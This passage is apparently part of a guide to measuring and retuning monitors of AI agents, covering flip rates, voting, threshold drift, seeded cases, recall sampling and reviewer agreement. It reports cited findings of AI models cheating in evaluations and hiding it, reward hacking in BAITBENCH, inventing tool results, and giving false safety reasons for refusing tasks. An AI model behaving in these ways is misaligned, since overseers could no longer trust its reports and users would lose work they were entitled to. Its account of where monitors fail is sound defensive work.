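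Numerical differences can arise when a server reuses saved work from an earlier request, as well as when batches vary. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied the effect of reuse by sending requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary. Staged monitors rely on this kind of reuse to limit the computation their second stage needs.

Small changes to a prompt's wording or format can also change results. In a 2023 study that Jarmak cites, format changes that kept a prompt's meaning moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points over 53 tasks, and by as much as 76. The study tested older models on mostly simple tasks, but newer models are still sensitive to such changes. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had four OpenAI models judge the same agent sessions under four prompts, and measured their agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa,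 which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Depending on the model, kappa was 0.23 to 0.39 higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

An agent's context changes even if nobody edits the prompt. The model may also read things such as a new file in a folder, the current date or an error message from a slow website, so two sessions with the same request rarely have the same input.

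A provider may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, and the new version may make errors that the old one never did. Jarmak advises locking in the exact version where the provider allows it, and otherwise recording that this was impossible.

### Clean tests and alerts that don't recur

An error that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 independent runs (0.99^100). By the rule of three described earlier, a developer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1% of runs. If a company runs the task 50,000 times a month, the 1% error would occur about 500 times a month.

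Testing 100 different tasks once each gives a fair estimate of the average error rate over similar tasks, but almost no information about how often any one task fails.

Fixes are hard to confirm for the same reason. Suppose an agent makes an error on 10% of runs, and a developer rewrites its instructions and sees ten clean runs. That would happen 35% of the time even if the new instructions had no effect.

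Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent. In a single run on five tasks, one configuration led by 0.054 on average, mainly because the other had an unusually low score on one task, where the gap was 0.300. After three runs of each, the average lead was 0.0035 and the two configurations had identical scores on that task.

Lists of known errors also go out of date. Many teams write a rule or a test for each failure they find, which works well for a fault that always looks the same. But an agent that once deleted a database table with a direct command may next time write a short script to do it, and a rule that matches the command won't match the script. Among the 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt, the most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times, so a rule that matched it word for word would have missed 92% of the answers. Rules about effects, such as "no deletion in the live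 database", stay useful longer than rules about wording.

A reviewer who receives an alert may try to reproduce it by running the task again. If the agent takes the dangerous action on 5% of runs, one rerun will look harmless 95% of the time, and the reviewer would need 14 reruns for a better than even chance of seeing the action again. Closing the alert as a false positive because the action didn't recur would usually be a mistake. The reviewer should judge the saved trajectory of the original run instead, so the operator has to keep the tool results, model version and settings along with the commands.

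Rerunning the monitor on the saved trajectory can mislead the reviewer. If the monitor flagged the case the first time and lets it pass the second time, the reviewer has learned that the case is close to the monitor's threshold, but little about whether the action was dangerous.

### Comparing several runs

Variation can also help find errors. If a model gives three incompatible answers to the same question, at least two are wrong, and a monitor can detect the conflict without having the right answer.

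The simplest version is a self-consistency check. The monitor samples several answers and measures how many agree with the most common one. Comparing the words doesn't work well, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, a method that researchers proposed in 2023 for detecting invented facts, deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is:

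H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Suppose a monitor collects ten answers to the question of when a contract expires. Six give 31 March in various formats, three give 30 April and one gives 31 May. The entropy H is then about 1.3 bits. If all ten gave 31 March, it would be zero. The operator sets a threshold on H as on any other score.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped, which usually requires another language model. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can both be correct answers to a question about Feynman, but the second is less specific. Under a rule that groups two answers only if each implies the other, they would be counted as disagreeing even though neither is wrong.

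Agents' actions are harder to check this way than answers are. Two trajectories can differ in every command and both be correct, and some actions, such as deleting a live table, can't be repeated to compare the results. A practical alternative is to sample several proposals for the next action before running any of them. If three of five proposals delete the branch "login-fix" and two ask the user which branch to delete, the disagreement is a good reason to escalate. Sampling five proposals takes five times as much compute as sampling one, so it makes sense only for actions that are hard to undo.

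In testing, where a sandbox can make repeated runs safe, developers can count successes directly. Jarmak distinguishes three measures. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on one attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

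pass^k = p^k

Pass^k is the probability that a task succeeds in all of k independent runs. A task with a 90% success rate has a pass^8 of only 43%. Developers usually estimate pass^k from a set of completed runs by taking all possible groups of k runs and calculating the share in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, this is 56 groups out of 120, or 47%.

Pass@k suits work in which someone checks the attempts and keeps the best one. Pass^k is the better measure for an agent that acts without supervision, because a single bad run can cause harm. In safety testing, success can mean that the agent took no unauthorised action, whether or not it finished its task.

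The two measures also separate unstable errors from repeatable ones. The table compares two invented agents that each solve 75% of tasks on an average run.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same quarter of tasks | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Fails every task on a quarter of runs | 75% | over 99.9% | 10% |

### Errors that every run repeats

Comparing runs can't detect errors that an agent makes every time. If a model has learned a wrong fact, or always misreads a certain kind of request, ten samples will all give the same wrong answer. Their agreement will be perfect and their entropy zero, just as they would be if the answer were correct.

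Missing information has the same effect, and it can mislead people as well as models. Gurram tested agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Three people labelled 100 of the sessions as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 91. But their reference answers only described the task. One, for example, was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without the temperature the tool should have returned.

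Gurram then wrote a program that worked out the correct result from the simulated tools. It could check 85 of the sessions, and it disagreed with the human majority on 18. Judged against the tools' correct output, the program was right in 16 of those cases, the human majority was right in none, and 2 were unclear. In 8 of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had made up a plausible result. The program was Gurram's own and only one person settled the disagreements, but checking a recalculated temperature takes little judgment.

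Finding repeated errors therefore requires information from outside the model. A program can check the state of a database, as in Advani's study of false success, or a reviewer can look up the original document. A different model may also help, but only where its errors differ from the first model's. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested 15 expected rankings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten runs of one judge, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them.

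Two of the 15 expectations failed with all the judges. The expectations may have been wrong, since nobody had established them independently. But in one case, differences in answer length could explain the result, so the judges may have shared a preference for longer answers. If so, adding more judges with that preference would have made the wrong verdict look more certain.

### How often monitors reverse their verdicts

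Researchers have studied inconsistency mostly in judges, which are language models that assess the quality of other models' answers. Judges work in much the same way as monitors.

Ayyagari ran four judge models ten times each at temperature zero. In each run, the judge made 5,000 comparisons, checking ten models' answers to the 500 difficult user requests in Arena-Hard against those of a fixed reference model. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the judge gave different verdicts on the same comparison.

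| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% |

The smallest of the three Claude models was by far the most consistent, so an operator can't assume that a more capable monitor will vary less between runs. All four models ran on Google's cloud platform, and Ayyagari could not tell how much of the difference came from the models rather than the software that served them. The provider may also have returned some saved verdicts instead of computing new ones, in which case the true rates of inconsistency are higher.

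Gemini's verdict changed between runs on about 12% of comparisons and was the same in all ten runs on the rest. That estimate comes from dividing the overall rate at which two runs disagreed (4.9%) by the rate on comparisons where the verdict ever changed (about 40%).

Other measurements at temperature zero are similar. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated a case exactly or added a meaningless random string to it.

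Verdicts vary more from run to run at ordinary temperatures than at temperature zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The figure exceeded 20% for 28% of the questions and was zero for many others. At temperature zero, the averages were 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

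Yagubyan's figures are not directly comparable with Ayyagari's. If a judge picks the same answer in nine of ten runs, Yagubyan's method gives 10%, because one run in ten deviates. Ayyagari's method gives 20%, because 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. Yagubyan also chose answers of nearly equal quality, which makes reversals more likely, and showed them in random order, which may have caused some of the reversals. Both judge models are now old.

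Yagubyan also rewrote the judges' instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because when verdicts on a question are nearly evenly split, two sets of 20 runs can easily produce different majorities even with the same prompt.

A monitor in ordinary traffic would probably have a lower flip rate than these judges, since most tool calls are plainly harmless. The rate would probably be higher in the alert queue than in the whole stream, because a larger share of the queue's calls score close to the threshold. A developer who sees the monitor block a command on Monday and allow the same command on Tuesday will reasonably trust it less.

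### Stable averages

Ayyagari's main judge changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but the same models beat the reference in all ten runs. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out over hundreds of requests.

An operator who looks only at averages can miss this kind of instability. Turan tested how reproducible the monitor's scores were on the 125 coding-agent actions by measuring the area under the risk–coverage curve in three runs at temperature zero. The curve plots the error rate among the actions the monitor allows against the share it allows, so a lower area is better. The area was 0.374 ± 0.002, even though the provider's service did not return exactly the same output each time.

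That average is very stable, but the verdicts on single actions could still change from run to run. The area under the curve depends only on how the dangerous actions rank against the harmless ones. If two dangerous actions swap scores, the curve stays the same, but a threshold between those scores would now stop the action it had allowed and allow the one it had stopped. All 83 dangerous actions could swap scores among themselves from run to run without changing the area.

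Turan got the same result, 0.374 ± 0.002, at a temperature of 0.7. Either the scores of individual actions hardly varied despite the deliberate randomness, or they varied and the differences averaged out. Each action's scores across runs would show which happened, but Turan does not report them.

The average is enough for a company estimating next month's workload, but a user whose files depend on one verdict needs that verdict to be right. An operator should therefore report the share of cases on which repeated verdicts disagree, alongside recall and the false positive rate.

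### Majority votes

Running the monitor several times and taking the majority verdict removes some of the instability. If each check wrongly flags a harmless case with probability f, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least two of three do so is:

3f²(1 − f) + f³

For f = 10%, this is 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001, or 2.8%. The table adds two other rules and shows how each changes a recall of 80%, assuming misses are also independent.

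| Rule for raising an alert | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One check flags the case | 10% | 80% |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| Any of three flags it | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| All three flag it | 0.1% | 51.2% |

The majority rule improves both figures here because each check is right more than half the time. But if the monitor recognises a dangerous case on only 30% of runs, taking the majority of three runs lowers the chance of catching it to 22%.

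The weak assumption is that the errors are independent. Three runs of one model receive the same text and instructions, so they often make the same mistake. Suppose 6 percentage points of the 10% false positive rate come from harmless cases that the monitor flags on every run. The other 4 points come from the remaining 94% of harmless cases, each of which the monitor flags about 4.3% of the time. A majority vote of three runs lowers those 4 points to about 0.5 but leaves the 6 unchanged, for a total of about 6.5%. Adding more runs could not bring the total below 6%.

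Using different models reduces this problem only if they don't share the cause of the error. Gurram tested a vote among GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini by changing one detail in the agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose by about 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%, according to Gurram's checking program. The rise was only 2.5 points when measured by the three-model vote and 4.6 when measured by GPT-4o-mini alone. All three models had the same uninformative reference answers that had misled the human labellers, and voting couldn't supply the temperature missing from those answers.

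Voting also multiplies the number of checks. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 votes to match the majority verdict of 50 votes with 95% probability, and 15 on the most variable questions. But since most cases get the same verdict every time, the operator can save the extra votes for cases near the threshold. In the million-call stream, checking only the 4,083 flagged calls twice more would add about 8,000 checks a day, compared with two million if every call were checked twice more. Like any later stage, though, these extra checks could not catch a dangerous call that the first check had allowed.

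### A fixed threshold after an update

Unlike run-to-run variation, an update can change the average score. Suppose the scores of harmless calls follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.65 then gives a false positive rate of 0.4%. If an update raises the mean by 0.3, the old threshold is only 2.35 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false positive rate rises to 0.93%. The table shows the effects of this and two other changes on the million-call stream.

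| Change in harmless scores | False positive rate | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Mean rises by 0.3 | 0.93% | 9,300 |
| Standard deviation rises by 10% | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Mean falls by 0.3 | 0.16% | 1,600 |

A shift of 0.3 would be hard to see in a plot of all the scores because the two curves overlap almost completely. But it would more than double the false alerts, because only the tail of the curve lies above a threshold this high. At three minutes per alert, daily review time would rise from about 204 hours to about 470.

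The operator would at least notice that. A fall in the mean is more dangerous because the shorter queue looks like an improvement. If the scores of dangerous calls also follow a bell curve with the same spread and fall by the same 0.3, recall drops from 83% to 74% while the queue shrinks by more than half.

An update to either the monitor or the agent can cause such a shift, because a new version of the monitor may score the same text differently, and a new version of the agent may write text that the old monitor scores differently. Ayyagari's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges is an example of the first case. The two versions ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Sonnet 4.6 was steadier on the Arena-Hard benchmark but less steady on MT-Bench, where the flip rate rose from 12.2% to 14.7%.

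Gurram's study includes evidence of the second kind. It tested a monitor that used only fixed rules, so it always gave the same verdict on the same trajectory. The monitor stopped an agent after the second failed tool call, or if the final answer contained a number that no tool had returned. Gurram ran it unchanged on five agents.

| Agent's model | Share of tasks the monitor stopped |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% |
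| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% |

Despite its low figure, Gemini completed only 5.6% of the checkable tasks correctly in separate runs without the monitor, the worst result of the seven agents tested. In 94% of those runs it called no tool, usually because it wrote its final answer before the software could run the call, and in about half it reported invented results. Runs without tool calls had no failed calls to count and no tool output to compare with the answer.

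These agents differ more than two versions of one product usually would, and all of them are old. But Gurram also found a large change with a single agent. At first the software gave GPT-4o-mini no information about which details each tool required, and the rule about failed calls stopped 139 of 600 tasks, or 23%. When the software included that information, the same rule applied to only 2.7% of recorded sessions. Neither the model nor the monitor had changed, so an operator who checks the threshold only after model updates would have missed the change.

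The monitor was also poor at choosing which tasks to stop. It stopped GPT-4o-mini on 186 checkable tasks. The agent had failed 100 of these in a run without the monitor, but stopping the same number at random would be expected to catch 130 failures. The comparison is less certain because the agent may have failed a task on one run and solved it on the other. Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero got different correctness labels on about 15% of tasks.

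## Measuring a monitor in use and retuning it

An operator can measure a monitor's precision from the alerts that reviewers already examine. Suppose reviewers examine a random 400 of the 4,083 daily alerts in the million-call example and find that 8 are real. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 1% to 4%. At three minutes per alert, this review takes 20 hours.

Recall is much harder to measure because nobody reviews what the monitor didn't flag. In the same example, 17 dangerous calls a day pass unflagged among roughly 996,000 harmless ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged calls would contain none of the 17 about 98% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 160,000 calls, which would take 8,000 hours.

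A sample with no dangerous calls also proves little. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless calls in a row only rule out a danger rate above 0.3%. At that rate, the monitor would miss about 3,000 dangerous calls a day, and its recall could be as low as 3%.

### Sampling unflagged calls by score

Missed calls are easier to find just below the threshold. Suppose 10 of the 17 missed calls are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged calls. A random sample of 1,000 of those 5,000 would include two missed calls on average, and at least one about 89% of the time.

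In stratified sampling, the operator divides the unflagged calls into score bands (strata) and samples some bands more heavily than others. Each sampled call therefore represents more calls in some bands than in others. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the standard weight, which is the number of calls in the band divided by the number sampled from it. The table uses invented results.

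| Score band | Calls | Sampled | Dangerous calls found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Middle | 95,000 | 500 | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| Low | 895,917 | 500 | 0 | 1,792 | 0 |

The monitor missed an estimated 10 dangerous calls, so its estimated recall is 83 out of 93, or 89%. An operator who forgot the weights would see 2 dangerous calls in 2,000, conclude that the monitor misses nearly 1,000 a day, and put recall at 8%.

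The true recall is 83%. The estimate is too high because the sample included none of the seven missed calls in the lower bands, as would usually happen. But a single dangerous call in the low band's sample would have added 1,792 to the estimated number of misses and cut estimated recall to about 4%. Stratified sampling measures misses near the threshold well but provides little information about dangerous calls that the monitor scores as perfectly safe.

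The operator also has to choose whether a test set should mirror real use or contain equal numbers of each kind of item. Jarmak describes a sample of 100 items that mirrors real use, with 95 routine items, 3 borderline ones and 2 defects. Missing one of the 2 defects lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each kind, one miss lowers it by only 2.5 points, but the operator has to reweight the results before applying them to real traffic.

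If the monitor outputs only yes or no, the operator can't use score bands. The operator can instead run a different monitor on a random share of the unflagged calls, much as OpenAI rechecks 5% of what its probes let through. In the million-call stream, a 5% sample would contain about six of the missed calls each week. If the second monitor also had a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would add about 200 false alerts a day, or ten hours of review. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator would multiply the confirmed misses by 20. That estimate would still be too low, because the second monitor would miss some of the same calls.

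### Seeded test cases

Operators can also measure recall with seeded test cases, which are known dangerous cases they place in the stream to see whether the monitor or a reviewer catches them. If a monitor catches 83 of 100 seeded cases, the 95% interval for its recall on such cases is roughly 74% to 89%.

Seeds that test a monitor take no reviewing time because software can remove them before they reach the queue, but seeds that test reviewers have to stay in the queue and look like any other alert. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was a seeded test of reviewers.

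Airport security is the best-known precedent. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on their answer. Many airports use each screener's hit rate to decide who needs retraining, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must train again and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats.

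Real threats may be harder to find than inserted ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. That figure is corrected for the extra missed images the researchers had deliberately included. In some images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such problems affected 8% of the images with threats inserted into bags and 65% of those with threats placed among loose items in a tray.

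If unrealistic seeds are easier to spot than real cases, the measured catch rate will be too high. Reviewers may also learn to look for signs of a seed instead of signs of danger. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the airport system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. For agents, a planted command to delete every file is a poor substitute for a force-push that the user only partly authorised. A monitor could catch nearly all seeds like the delete command and still miss most real cases like the force-push.

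Operators can make seeds more realistic by copying trajectories from real incidents and changing the names, targets and wording, but these seeds still represent only failures that somebody noticed.

Seeds can also help reviewers catch more problems, because people miss fewer targets when targets seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search groups of letters for a T that appeared 10% of the time. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra targets, with feedback, among 250 ordinary trials.

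When students looked for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew attention to shapes like that letter but didn't make people inspect more items. If reviewers of agents behave the same way, seeding only deletions will make them better at catching deletions but perhaps not data leaks. In this experiment, one trial in six was a seed, equivalent to about 33 in a queue of 200 alerts. Few operators could spare that much reviewing time, so their seeds will probably be more useful for measuring performance than for improving it.

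Some seeded attacks never reach the monitor because the agent resists them first. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode. But even without auto mode, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks on average, so the results could provide very little evidence of what the monitor would have caught. To measure the monitor's recall, an operator has to give it the dangerous call directly.

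### When reviewers disagree

All these measurements depend on someone being able to tell which cases are dangerous, and qualified people often disagree about that. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two people label the same way, but it is misleadingly high when most cases are harmless.

In Jarmak's example, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10, so they agree 90% of the time. But each grader passes 90% of the items, and two people who passed 90% at random would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's kappa divides the graders' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

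Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. Let P be the share of reviewer pairs who agree on a case, averaged over all cases, and let pⱼ be the share of all labels that fall in category j. Then:

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Caldwell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 for agreement among the five penetration testers who labelled the ScopeJudge data. If about 7.7% of all their labels were violations, chance agreement would be 86%, and an average pair of testers would have agreed on about 95% of calls.

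The remaining disagreement matters because violations are rare. The testers disagreed on 11.9% of calls, or about 580, while the majority found only about 380 violations. If one tester's objection were enough to make a call a violation, there would be many more violations, and every monitor's recall and precision would change.

Turan's three language-model personas had a lower kappa, 0.52, on the 125 coding-agent actions. Turan chose difficult actions and gave the personas different attitudes to risk, so this doesn't show that models agree less than people do. The cautious and compliance-focused personas agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, but the pragmatic persona agreed less with the other two, at 0.42 and 0.47. People who disagree in this way need a clear policy on acceptable risk more than they need better technical information.

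Agreement between two monitors can vary greatly from task to task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build predictive models from invented data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified 1,258 runs as reward hacking or not, and agreed on 93.6% of them (kappa 0.87).

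In one task, the data contained nothing to learn, so an honest agent should have scored about 50%. The kappa between the two judges on that task was only 0.52. The Claude judge classed 11.7% of the runs as reward hacking, and the GPT judge classed 21.0%. Prasad and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges, which differed on how far above 50% a score could be through luck. A company would therefore report almost twice as much cheating with the GPT judge as with the Claude judge on the same runs. The overall kappa didn't show this disagreement because the judges agreed on about 97% of runs in the other two tasks.

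Judges can also agree and both be wrong. People labelled 31 of the runs without seeing the verdicts. The judges agreed in 23 of the usable cases, and in 18 of those they matched the human label. The researchers had concentrated on difficult cases, so these figures don't give the judges' error rate on ordinary runs.

A low rate of labelling errors can make estimated recall far too low. Suppose a reviewer wrongly labels 1% of harmless calls as dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged calls would then produce about 10 apparent misses, even though it probably contains no real ones. Scaling those 10 up to the whole stream gives about 10,000 missed calls a day and lowers estimated recall from 83% to below 1%. The same error rate would raise measured precision only from 2% to 3%.

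A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before the operator applies any weights. If some cases remain disputed, the operator can report recall as a range by counting them first as dangerous and then as harmless.

The second person should not see the earlier verdict. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), which examines agents that give false safety reasons for refusing a task, an annotator who could see a judge model's labels agreed with all 30 of them. On another batch, with the labels hidden, agreement was 29 of 32. The batches were small and contained different cases, so seeing the labels may not explain the gap. Hiding them is still an easy precaution, and an operator can do it by mixing flagged and unflagged cases in one queue.

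### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

It is hard to draw conclusions from flagged cases alone. Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions is an example. Serious unrequested harm, defined as a severity of at least 7 out of 10, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

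Both percentages are precision figures for the safety pipeline that flagged the sessions. Converting them into shares of all sessions takes two more numbers:

harmful share of all sessions = precision × share flagged / recall

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged or the pipeline's recall. The table shows what would happen if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions three times as often and caught every harmful session in both groups.

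| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of flagged sessions (published) | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of sessions flagged (invented) | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

With these numbers, auto mode is slightly worse. If recall is the same in both groups, the published ranking reverses once the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other group. There is no evidence that it did. If it flagged them less often, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than published.

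Users chose their own mode, which adds more uncertainty. They may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and session length may also differ between modes. Agents in auto mode can work for longer without stopping, which gives them more chances to cause harm in each session. A comparison per tool call might therefore favour auto mode more strongly. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training, and their work may not be typical.

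The grading could favour auto mode. A model judged how explicitly the user had asked for each action, and auto mode's classifier most often makes mistakes on this same judgement. If the classifier allowed a harmful action because it misread the user's consent, a similar model could make the same mistake when grading and record that the user had asked for the action. The grader would be less likely to repeat an earlier mistake in manual sessions, because they had not passed through the classifier.

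Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions either. If each group had 200, the percentages would mean about 13 harmful sessions in one and 5 in the other, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Chance couldn't plausibly explain the same percentages if each group had 2,000.

The result is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't establish that auto mode reduces harm. A stronger study would randomly assign the default mode to new users, sample sessions at random whether or not the pipeline had flagged them, and hide the mode from the graders. It would need a very large sample because harm is so rare.

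### Counting cheating with an imperfect monitor

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was more cautious with its own counts in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke a stated rule. A language-model monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning, and labelled both the whole run and individual actions.

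The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. It then estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cheating that people had found by hand. Every model in the study tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from AISI's charts that range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI presents the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

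A count of flagged runs is a lower bound only if false positives are rarer than misses. If a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f flags a share a of all runs, the true share is:

x = (a − f) / (r − f)

For GPT-5.4, the published figure, a, is 14.1%. If the monitor's recall was 80%, the true rate would be 17.6% with no false positives and 12.1% with a false positive rate of 5%. It would equal the published figure at a false positive rate of about 3.3%. AISI's revisions make a rate that high less likely, but its account doesn't include a figure for the remaining false positives.

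The recall estimate may also be too optimistic, as AISI cautions, because cheating that people can find by hand is probably easier for a monitor to find.

Lower bounds also can't reliably rank the models by how much they cheat. A model with a low count may cheat less, or the monitor may catch less of its cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, which could make those cases harder to detect. Asking the models wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

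### A retuning cycle

A monitor's error rates change as its surroundings change, so an operator has to repeat these measurements. A practical cycle has six steps:

1. Record the versions of the monitor, its instructions and threshold, the agent and its tools alongside every score.
2. Have two people independently judge a random sample of alerts and settle their disagreements.
3. Review a stratified sample of unflagged cases and weight the results.
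4. Track how many alerts reviewers close per hour, and what share of seeded cases the monitor and the reviewers each catch.
5. Reset the threshold using recent cases.
6. Test the new version on cases that nobody used to tune it, then release it.

The two figures in the fourth step are most useful together. For example, a reviewer might go from closing 20 alerts an hour to closing 60. If they still catch the same share of seeds, the alerts may have become easier or more repetitive. If that share falls, the reviewer is probably closing alerts without reading them.

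A team that gets few seeds is slow to notice such a fall. Suppose a team normally catches 80% of seeds, gets 20 seeds a week, and investigates any week with 12 or fewer catches. If the true catch rate falls to 60%, the team has about a 58% chance of noticing in any one week. If the rate is still 80%, it investigates needlessly in about 3% of weeks.

Resetting the threshold after an update can reduce recall. In the earlier example, an update raised the average score of harmless calls by 0.3 and more than doubled the false alerts. Raising the threshold from 2.65 to 2.95 would bring false alerts back to 4,000 a day. But if the scores of dangerous calls had not risen too, recall would fall from 83% to 74%. The operator would then have to accept nine more misses a day, pay for more review, or return to the old monitor.

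Before release, the operator should run the old and new versions of the monitor on the same cases and compare the results case by case, as Jarmak recommends for agents. Suppose the new version catches 8 of 100 saved dangerous cases that the old one missed, and misses 2 that the old one caught. Recall on this set has risen by six points. But if each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time, so the operator needs more cases.

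For harmless traffic, the new version can score live calls for a few days without blocking anything. Reviewers only need to check calls on which the two versions disagree, because the other calls can't affect how the versions compare.

Any change to the monitor, the agent or the agent's tools should trigger the cycle, as should a new group of users or a new kind of work. A confirmed miss, a fall in the seeded catch rate, or a sudden change in the number of alerts should also trigger it.

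An operator can detect unannounced changes to a provider's model by rescoring a fixed set of saved cases every day. If the scores shift by more than they usually vary between runs, the monitor has changed and its threshold needs checking.
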